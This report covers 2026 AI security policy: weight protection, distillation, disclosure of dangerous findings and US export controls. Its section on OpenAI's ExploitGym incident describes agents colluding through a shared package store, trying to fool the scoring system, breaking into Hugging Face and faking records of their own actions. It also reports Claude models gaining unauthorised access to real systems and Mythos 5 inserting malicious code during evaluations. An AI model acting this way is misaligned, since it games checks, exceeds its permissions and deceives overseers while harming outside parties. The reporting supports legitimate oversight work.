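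The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. They disagreed most about state attackers. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The higher security levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

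In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. A draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) cites US government standards for rooms that hold classified information and for blocking the signals that leak from electronic equipment.

### What companies say they have achieved

AI companies rarely say which security level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a speaker could only estimate companies' levels, and said that some developers still kept model weights on researchers' laptops.

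Anthropic has published more detail than most developers about how it protects its weights. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger protections, called ASL-3, that it introduced with Claude Opus 4. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that these protect the weights against most attackers who do not work for a state. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights, and privileged users must log in again every hour. Anthropic excluded three groups from that claim: state programmes that specifically target it, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. This roughly corresponds to SL3 without its full protection against insiders.

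*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* again excludes states from the company's security claim and says that no frontier developer can yet stop them. Critics doubt even the narrower claim. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company had promised to withstand corporate spies, including any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all host Claude for their customers.

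Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry, as the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes, but does not promise to reach it alone.

A company can consider a model too dangerous to publish and also admit that a determined government could steal it. Although keeping the model closed gives much less protection against the most capable attackers, it still stops the much larger number of people who could download published weights but could not steal them. A government that stole the weights would also have little reason to share them.

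Research ideas are even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from July 2026, points out that they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass one on in a short conversation. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A rival with such information would still have to train its own model.

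### Copying a model through its answers

Companies routinely distil their own models, training a smaller, cheaper one on a larger one's outputs. A rival can distil a competitor's model the same way without seeing its weights. For example, it could ask a closed model to fix 100,000 software bugs, record every step the model takes, discard the failed attempts, and train its own model to reproduce the steps from the successful ones.

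A model's reasoning is especially useful to a rival trying to copy it. A finished answer might include only the line of code to change, while the reasoning shows how the model found the fault and what it ruled out. The rival still needs a good model of its own to start from, and it copies only the skills the original model uses to answer its questions.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale, using over 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, according to Perficient's *Anthropic Accuses DeepSeek of Distillation Attacks on Claude* (2026). Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, which it said focused on programming and tool use. It said it caught that campaign in progress and that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.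 It linked another campaign to Moonshot because request details matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff, and said Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and outsiders cannot check the account records behind them.

The White House issued a memorandum on distillation on 23 April. In July, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of building a sophisticated internal platform for distilling American models.

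### How much distillation explains

*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who did not think distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance, even though OpenAI would benefit if customers believed that Chinese models were mere copies. Nathan Lambert also considers the effect of distillation overstated, and thinks it is becoming less important as training methods change.

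To test whether its transcripts would help a rival, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on records of real use, with and without measures that hide some of the reasoning, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The measures clearly reduced the gains in programming and cyberattacks, while the results in biology were mixed. So a model can gain dangerous skills by training on another model's outputs, but the experiment does not show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from Claude. Z.ai, for example, also improved GLM-5.3's cyber skills by letting it practise in controlled environments.

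Decisions about what to keep closed depend partly on how much of open models' progress comes from distillation. If most of it does, every closed model offered to the public helps open models catch up, and better defences against distillation would give society more time to prepare. If little of it does, those defences will mostly inconvenience legitimate users.

### What the defences cost

Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. With Fable 5, it also began to paraphrase the comments the model writes between tool calls. Customers and researchers therefore see less of how the model reached an answer. Anthropic described these defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

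Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a later restriction on software developers. On several recent models, including Fable 5.1, new API accounts can no longer edit the conversation around a record of the model's reasoning. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the restriction applies to all API accounts. Anthropic presumably worries that someone could alter the conversation to make the model reveal its reasoning. It acknowledges that such edits also have legitimate uses, and offers alternatives for some of them.

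Anthropic also took measures it did not announce clearly. WinBuzzer (2026) describes the hidden safeguard that the company apologised for in June as a defence against distillation, but Anthropic said it concerned "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. The post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the launch announcement promised to tell users when the distillation filter switched them to a weaker model. The announcement did not mention the safeguard on AI development, which Anthropic described only in a longer technical document. The people most likely to trigger that safeguard were AI researchers, including some who might have wanted to study Fable itself.

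Blocking distillation may also make theft more attractive. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the company's concern that rivals will have more reason to try to steal its models' weights as other ways of getting the models' abilities become harder.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in began when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cybersecurity filters turned off for the test.

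The benchmark's creators estimated that 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but they discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. In five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

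Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text without attacking anything. But they believed the scoring system would read the record of their work and fail them for using the wrong method. Hundreds of them then cooperated on ways to fool the scoring system. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others.

The agents searched for a way into Hugging Face to find records of other ExploitGym runs, which they hoped would show how the scoring worked. They broke in on 11 July, with about 700 agents taking part. METR found that they were trying more to understand the scoring system than to steal answers. They recognised the attack was outside their assigned task but thought it would help the group. OpenAI's scoring system did not run the check they were trying to evade, so the text they already had would have passed.

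The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the records METR examined contained faked steps, although all the fakes it found were small experiments. OpenAI reported that agents compromised more of its own systems after Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

Joshua Saxe, who previously led AI security at Meta, told ChinaTalk that basic, well-known precautions would have prevented this. OpenAI had isolated the agents poorly, and apparently nobody was watching them. He blamed the pressure to release models quickly. A harder problem, he said, is that developers want to train agents on realistic tasks, which need some access to the outside world. Worst-case tests increase the danger because testers deliberately switch off the filters.

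Other organisations had similar failures. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). An outside company had set up the test environment incorrectly. The earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic began checking its records only after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, according to a letter published by Rep. Casar's office.

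The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident in late July, when it ran one cyber challenge 122 times with models that had internet access. In ten of the runs, the models took a total of 19 actions against real targets. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. In the most serious action, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine fix.

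### Both sides of the openness debate claim support

Closed models had blocked Hugging Face's requests because its investigation involved sending them the attackers' actual commands. The company used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events on its own machines, which kept the sensitive data in-house. Uren quotes the company as saying that this took hours instead of the usual days. Customers of closed models are losing some of that privacy. Anthropic, for instance, plans to retain data from its most capable models for 30 days to detect misuse spread over many requests.

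In *Lessons from the hacks*, Lambert (2026) concluded that the world needs more open models close to the frontier. He argued that the leading companies are too busy to watch their models properly, and that independent researchers can study such risks in depth only on models they control. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the agents' exact instructions and describe the models involved. He thought banning open models would only delay the spread of these abilities and would weaken the incentive to prepare for it.

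People who fear open models can also cite the incident as an example of what such a model might do. Uren expected open models to be capable of similar attacks soon, but he opposed an outright American ban on foreign open models because they meet needs that closed ones do not. Saxe thought governments would probably train open models such as GLM-5.3 for their own hacking operations.

OpenAI could at least deactivate and encrypt the research model afterwards and restrict access to it. But keeping the weights private does not contain a model that can act on the internet. Hugging Face's success is also less reassuring for open developers than it seems, because the defenders needed a model that would answer their requests, and attackers want one too.

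### What outside auditors can see

Withdrawing the model also meant that nobody outside OpenAI could query it. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and read records that included the agents' unedited reasoning, which customers do not normally see. They could request data but could not search the company's systems themselves.

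OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and agreed seven questions with them. The questions did not cover how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

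More access improved the investigation. The team initially planned to stay for two days and worked from about 285 records. After it pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied a second, overlapping set of 1,196. The investigators then substantially revised their report. But the records contained far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Some of the attacking agents had run on the same model, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

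Security audits face a different obstacle, because describing a weakness can help someone exploit it. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. The public version of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* omits a description of simple ways to disable the monitoring. It also lists ten protections for the company's model weights, but Anthropic removed the caveats on six of them without identifying which six. The public therefore knows that the protections have limits but cannot judge how serious those limits are.

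An auditor who sees the full version can judge it, but giving more people sensitive information creates more opportunities for leaks. However, most audits do not require a copy of the weights. RAND's SL3 calls for software that lets authorised people work with a model without copying it. Auditors could use this kind of software to test a model with its filters off, and could visit the company's premises to read the records of its behaviour.

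A company can still refuse to let outside investigators in. RUSI (2026), a report from a British defence think tank, requires only that a third-party evaluation come from a separate organisation, and doesn't specify who chooses the questions. According to The Decoder, METR has urged companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. American lawmakers proposed bills after the break-in, but METR investigated OpenAI at the company's invitation. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and it stands by its conclusions. It acknowledged that, while drafting and editing its report, it had considered whether the findings might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

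## Deciding which research findings to publish

OpenAI and METR had to agree on how much of the Hugging Face investigation to make public. Researchers face a similar decision whenever a paper, a dataset or a newly found flaw could help someone do harm. A published method, like released model weights, cannot be recalled. Researchers also cannot use filters or user accounts to restrict how people use a finding, so they can control only what they publish, when, and who sees it first.

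### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

The debate over GPT-2 led Shevlane and Dafoe to write *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), an influential analysis of whether to publish research findings. They noticed that both sides had borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics replied that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them, which is what security researchers often say about software flaws.

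Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons from software would carry over to AI. They give no formula, but their reasoning amounts to a subtraction:

**security value of publishing = harm that defenders prevent with the finding − harm that attackers add with it**

Publishing a finding adds little harm if attackers would have discovered it themselves or learned it from each other, or if they cannot understand or apply it. The people who gain most are therefore skilled enough to use the finding but not to make it. Who they are depends on what the researchers release. An insight alone mainly helps strong teams that were already close to it, working code helps people who could not have written it, and trained weights help people who could not afford the training.

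Publishing a finding gives defenders little more than a warning unless a fix exists, enough people work on it, and it reaches those at risk quickly and cheaply.

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision about publishing they would like the whole field to make. They reject the argument, which researchers often make, that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same result. Their rule is stricter than a test of marginal risk that counts rivals' future releases, because it doesn't let each group justify publishing by saying that the others are about to.

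The analysis covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the ordinary benefits of science. A finding that makes attacks somewhat easier may still be worth publishing for its medical or economic value.

### Software flaws, viruses and locks

Software flaws are usually best disclosed after a delay. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret forever gives little protection. The delay lets the maker finish the patch before everyone learns where the flaw is.

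In biology, a fix may not exist. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against. A paper that explains how to make a dangerous virus could help an attacker at once, while defenders might wait years for a treatment. The case for publishing is stronger if researchers can develop a treatment reasonably quickly.

A fix can also exist but spread too slowly. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how to work out the master key to a building from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the lock system in each building, and locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible.

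Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI research often exposed weaknesses that, like flaws in physical locks, are harder to fix than flaws in software. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, and no software update can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Tools for detecting fakes can also help forgers. Grover's developers found that the fake news articles it generated were harder to detect once its own detector had let them through. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

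That conclusion rests mainly on cases of AI that deceives people. When an AI model finds a flaw in a web browser, it is an ordinary software flaw, and the usual argument for disclosure applies as long as someone can patch it in time.

### Ways to hold back a result

An organisation's own reviewers usually see a result first. They can work out whom it affects, whom to warn and what to leave out. But they work for the organisation, which may also want to protect its reputation or its lead over competitors.

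If a result affects somebody's product, the researchers can tell the owner privately and agree on a publication date. This is called coordinated disclosure. Anthropic used it for an attack on HAWK, a method of digitally signing messages that was a candidate for a US standard. HAWK is a form of post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break many of today's cryptographic methods if anyone built a large enough one.

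Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK by a factor of about 67 million, although the larger versions remained impractical to break. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. No real product used HAWK yet, so the company could safely release a full paper and working demonstration code.

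Researchers can also delay a paper when there is no single owner to warn, or publish only part of it. They might describe a weakness and its remedy but withhold the code or data. This slows less skilled attackers most, but the delay may be short. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a paper often prompts others to build the missing tools.

After authors submit a paper, reviewers at some large machine learning conferences can flag it for ethics specialists, who may ask for changes. This check often comes too late to keep dangerous findings from spreading, because many authors post their papers online before review.

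### When AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

Coordinated disclosure depends on the owner being able to fix a flaw before the deadline, which is often 90 days. Suppose, for illustration, that a project's maintainers can fix ten flaws a month and an AI system reports 100 at once. After 90 days, 70 are still open, and the actual backlog from Project Glasswing was worse. If the finder publishes at the deadline, attackers learn about 70 unfixed flaws. If the finder waits until every flaw is fixed, the last one stays secret for ten months, and anyone with a similar model may find it in the meantime.

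AI therefore strengthens the arguments both for and against publication. Attackers are more likely to find a flaw by themselves, which makes secrecy less useful, but slower repairs make publication more dangerous. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August 2026, warned that defenders had limited time before AI-enabled attacks became far more widespread.

Someone who finds security flaws can help the people who fix them by checking each report before sending it, sending the worst flaws first and attaching a proposed patch. These steps take time. The AI model Mythos Preview took a week to find a better attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Anthropic expects human checking to become a bottleneck in academic cryptography,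 as it already has in software security.

### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

A good example of careful disclosure comes from biology. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, used AI to redesign a known toxin and sent the sequences to four DNA companies. Virtually all of the sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025).

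Publishing this immediately would have told attackers about a weakness that nobody had fixed. The researchers instead worked with the companies and developers of screening software to measure the problem and write patches. They generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins on computers, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The results appeared in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the discovery, when patches were already in use. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that the patches greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the originals.

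AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the four screening systems left hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences unflagged before the patches. Afterwards, each missed only a few percent.

The weakness in the software was real, but it was harder to exploit than the computer tests alone suggested, and those figures do not mean that hundreds of working toxins had been within an attacker's reach. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested redesigned versions of harmless proteins and concluded that the AI tools of the time could not reliably keep a protein active while also hiding it from screening. Checking whether a design worked also took significant time, skill and money.

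The published paper describes the problem and the remedy. To see the more sensitive material, such as the AI-generated sequences, researchers must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which grants access in tiers. Because IBBIS is a neutral third party, Microsoft does not choose which rivals or critics may check its work. Other scientists can still try to replicate the study, but must wait for approval.

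The case went well partly because this biological weakness had a software fix. A few developers could write the patches, and DNA companies could install them much faster than anyone could develop a vaccine. The patches have no effect at companies that don't screen their orders.

### Graded access to biological data

Some biological data can be hazardous because of what an AI model could learn from it. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from such viruses. This made it better at predicting other such sequences that it had not seen. Filtering therefore offers limited protection while anyone can download the excluded data.

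*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into Biosecurity Data Levels, with tighter access at higher levels. Controls would focus on the most concerning pathogen data, to limit the harm to research and open science. Jaspreet Pannu, a co-author, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it". Pannu also said that no expert-backed guidance yet identified which data posed meaningful risks. Some developers were guessing and voluntarily excluding viral data.

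For the models themselves, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) suggests ranking biological AI tools by risk and checking users of the riskier ones more carefully.

Graded access works best for new data, because people already have copies of public data. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) supports the proposal but warns that it could delay the response to an outbreak. In January 2020, scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus publicly, and vaccine developers started work from it within days. If they had needed to apply for access, even a two-week review would have been a harmful delay. Any such scheme needs a fast exception for emergencies, and the people running it would have to decide when to use it while they still knew little about the disease.

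### The cryptographic findings of 2026

Cryptography falls between software and biology in how easily weaknesses can be fixed. Replacements for a weak method often exist, but organisations need years to install them everywhere. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four sets of findings in different ways, the last jointly with OpenAI.

| Finding | Who learned of it early | What became public |
|---|---|---|
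| Faster attack on HAWK, which nobody yet used | HAWK's designers, US government, industry partners | Full paper and attack code, 28 July |
| Faster attack on a weakened form of AES | US government, industry partners | Full paper and some of the model's reasoning, 28 July |
| Quantum attack on some structured lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards | Outside cryptographers (from 16 November), US government | The mathematical results, 30 November |
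| Weaknesses in some cryptography already in use | US government | Their existence, but not the methods, in December |

For the lattice results, Anthropic consulted several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026) describes CIRG as advising researchers on how to disclose advances and inform the people affected. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared on the same day as the findings. The group judged that the attack did not threaten current standards, because it needed a large quantum computer and far more computation than older attacks. CIRG still advised developing more alternatives, because someone might improve the attack.

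The last set of findings was more serious. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but said these did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

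*AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that identified the affected method as elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messaging and banking. The vulnerability reportedly affects only a weaker version of the method. Anthropic had known of the vulnerability since at least October, and OpenAI replicated the finding in November.

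Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis gives strong reasons to withhold the methods for now. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and US government agencies have until 2035. The new cryptography also cannot protect encrypted messages that adversaries have already copied. The National Security Agency has warned that adversaries are collecting such messages to decrypt later (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

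However, the secret may not last. If the newspaper's dates are right, a second company confirmed the weakness within weeks. Even without the method, other researchers now know there is a weakness to look for.

Defenders' preparations also give attackers clues. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* that from March 2027 Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one kind of elliptic-curve key when certificate authorities use it to vouch for websites. Website owners have to know what to replace, so the companies cannot protect them without revealing something to attackers.

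### Security reasons and commercial ones

When Anthropic published research on attacks in July, it included the time and money each attack had taken and some of its researchers' instructions to the model. In December, it published none of these details. Security is the obvious explanation for most of the change, since the later findings affected systems that people were using.

The missing discovery dates are harder to explain. A date does not reveal how an attack works, although it might help a rival or a government estimate how strong a model it would need. It would also show how long the companies had known about the weaknesses, which could help the public judge the companies.

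Commercial secrecy usually has no natural end, because nobody has to install a fix before the company can publish. Developers had been disclosing less about their training data and code for years, and Anthropic hides much of its models' reasoning to prevent distillation. A company that withholds a finding for security reasons should be able to name the people it is protecting and the event that would let it publish. The December statement explains well who needs time, but sets no condition for releasing the methods.

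A company can have both motives, as well as a reason to publicise alarming results that make its models look powerful. Outside experts can correct such impressions if they have the details. After Anthropic published its July results, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) called the HAWK attack very meaningful but described the AES result as "very much a small increment in our knowledge". CIRG similarly corrected impressions of the lattice results. Without the methods, independent experts cannot judge how serious the December weaknesses are. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) recounts the unfounded rumours that circulated alongside the true ones.

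Withholding failed attempts also has a downside, because a cipher that survives a month of attack by a strong model deserves more confidence than one that nobody tested. CIRG asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. But a complete list of the systems that resisted would reveal by omission which ones had failed, so companies may have to delay releasing some of this information as well.

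Safety research also depends on outside scrutiny. Outside tests showed that tamper-resistant training was far weaker than its inventors had reported. If the inventors had kept their methods secret, developers might still believe the original figures and publish model weights because of them.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that adversaries can make the same discoveries and that cryptography earns trust by surviving attack. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument does not depend on that interest. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, cites a Reuters report that by 7 December Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some cryptography work while the NSA considered new rules,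 including one that would let the government see findings first. The NSA denies that it is slowing technological advances. If the pause lasts, defenders will have to wait longer to learn which other systems are weak.

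## United States: voluntary review, export controls and bills

No federal statute requires developers to get permission before they release a model. In 2026 the government relied instead on a voluntary review and on export control law, which Congress did not write with hosted AI models in mind. In December the National Security Agency (NSA), which had been involved in reviewing AI models since June, was considering rules for cryptography research.

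### The June executive order

President Trump created the review, which is for models with advanced cyber capabilities, on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The NSA's director consults other officials and uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners.

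The government cannot compel a developer to do anything under this review. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

A draft from May allowed 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 and published the results 22 days after the model's release, so 30 days should be enough for similar tests, but 14 might not have been.

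The order also tries to speed up the repair of software flaws. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to check reported flaws and decide which to patch first. Another agency has to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. These measures address the backlog of unfixed flaws that Project Glasswing exposed, but the order provides no new money for them.

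The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, identifies several ways the review could fail. Major developers might decline to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, or the review period might be too short to find the risks. The details companies hand over would also make federal computers a more attractive target for spies. Because the threshold depends on a model's cyber skills, a model dangerous only in biology would not meet it.

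### How two Claude models went offline

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the public and restricted versions of the same model. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

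Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that a particular export requires a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers that may be involved with weapons of mass destruction. The letters let the department act against one company without first writing a public rule. They usually concern specific buyers, but Lutnick's covered every foreign person in the world.

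The stated concern was that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports that a US company told senior officials that researchers had found a way to do this. The bypass reportedly gave access to the model's unrestricted ability to find unknown software flaws and write exploits for them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. If so, they were still worth fixing but were a poor reason to restrict only Anthropic.

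Anthropic could not check each user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order was aimed at foreigners, but American customers also lost access, including defenders who had been using Mythos to find flaws.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5, the more restricted version, stayed offline, which makes sense given that the concern was about members of the public getting past the filters. The administration lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

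*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the reversal showed how hard it is to sustain such a restriction while comparable abilities are available elsewhere. That may be right, but the government could also have ended the controls because it had got the safeguards it wanted. The 18 days of controls show that Commerce can make a hosted model unavailable worldwide by sending a letter.

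### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick's first letter relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require licences when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

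Lawyers doubted that either power extended this far. The act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, and the law firm Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify what that was. The firm also believes this was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

It is also unclear whether a user receives any technology at all. If a programmer in Canada asks Fable to repair some code, the programmer gets the repaired code, but the weights stay on a server in the United States. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as access to a capability, without possession of the technology behind it.

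Commerce's past guidance supports the sceptics. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. Under a 2016 rule, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, potential access to a technology does not by itself count as receiving it. The essay excludes employees who work directly with the weights, for whom the government's case is stronger. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that its supporters think the department lacks that power now.

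Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation on those services concerns particular countries, and nobody had previously used it to require licences for every foreigner everywhere.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its authority. Because Commerce lifted the controls so soon, a court may never decide the question, and the department could impose similar controls again. Under the broadest reading of its letter, any American company that sells AI services to foreigners might need a licence. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish the technical features that concern it, so that developers would know in advance which models it might restrict.

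### When a voluntary request is hard to refuse

On the day of the second letter, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, instead of making the model available to everyone as planned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

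The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events turned a voluntary review into licensing. The government had shown with Anthropic that it could remove a company's main product from the market. Two weeks later OpenAI, which had seen this happen, accepted a request to limit its own launch and then waited for approval before going further, although no law required it to wait.

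The argument also has support outside the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favours technological progress, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. The paper says the order led to involuntary preapproval, as its author had predicted when Trump signed it. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called the result a "shadow AI policy", made through interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

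There is strong evidence that the government influenced when OpenAI released GPT-5.6, because OpenAI said so. It is less clear that companies now need permission. OpenAI described the limited preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process, and the delay lasted 12 days. Neither case shows what would happen to a company that openly refused.

A formal licensing system would be much easier to challenge. Just Security points out in an essay on the order that the administration would need a statute to require permits, and that courts would quickly block an attempt without one. When a company accepts a request, a court has very little to review. The government's weak formal powers may therefore make informal pressure more attractive to it.

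Adam Conner, who wrote the analysis for the Center for American Progress, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to one person having that power in secret. He imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a model before an election, or delays a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

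These abuses are hypothetical, but the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the export directive was part of the same dispute. The Commerce Department did not publish its reasons at the time, so the suspicion was hard to confirm or dismiss.

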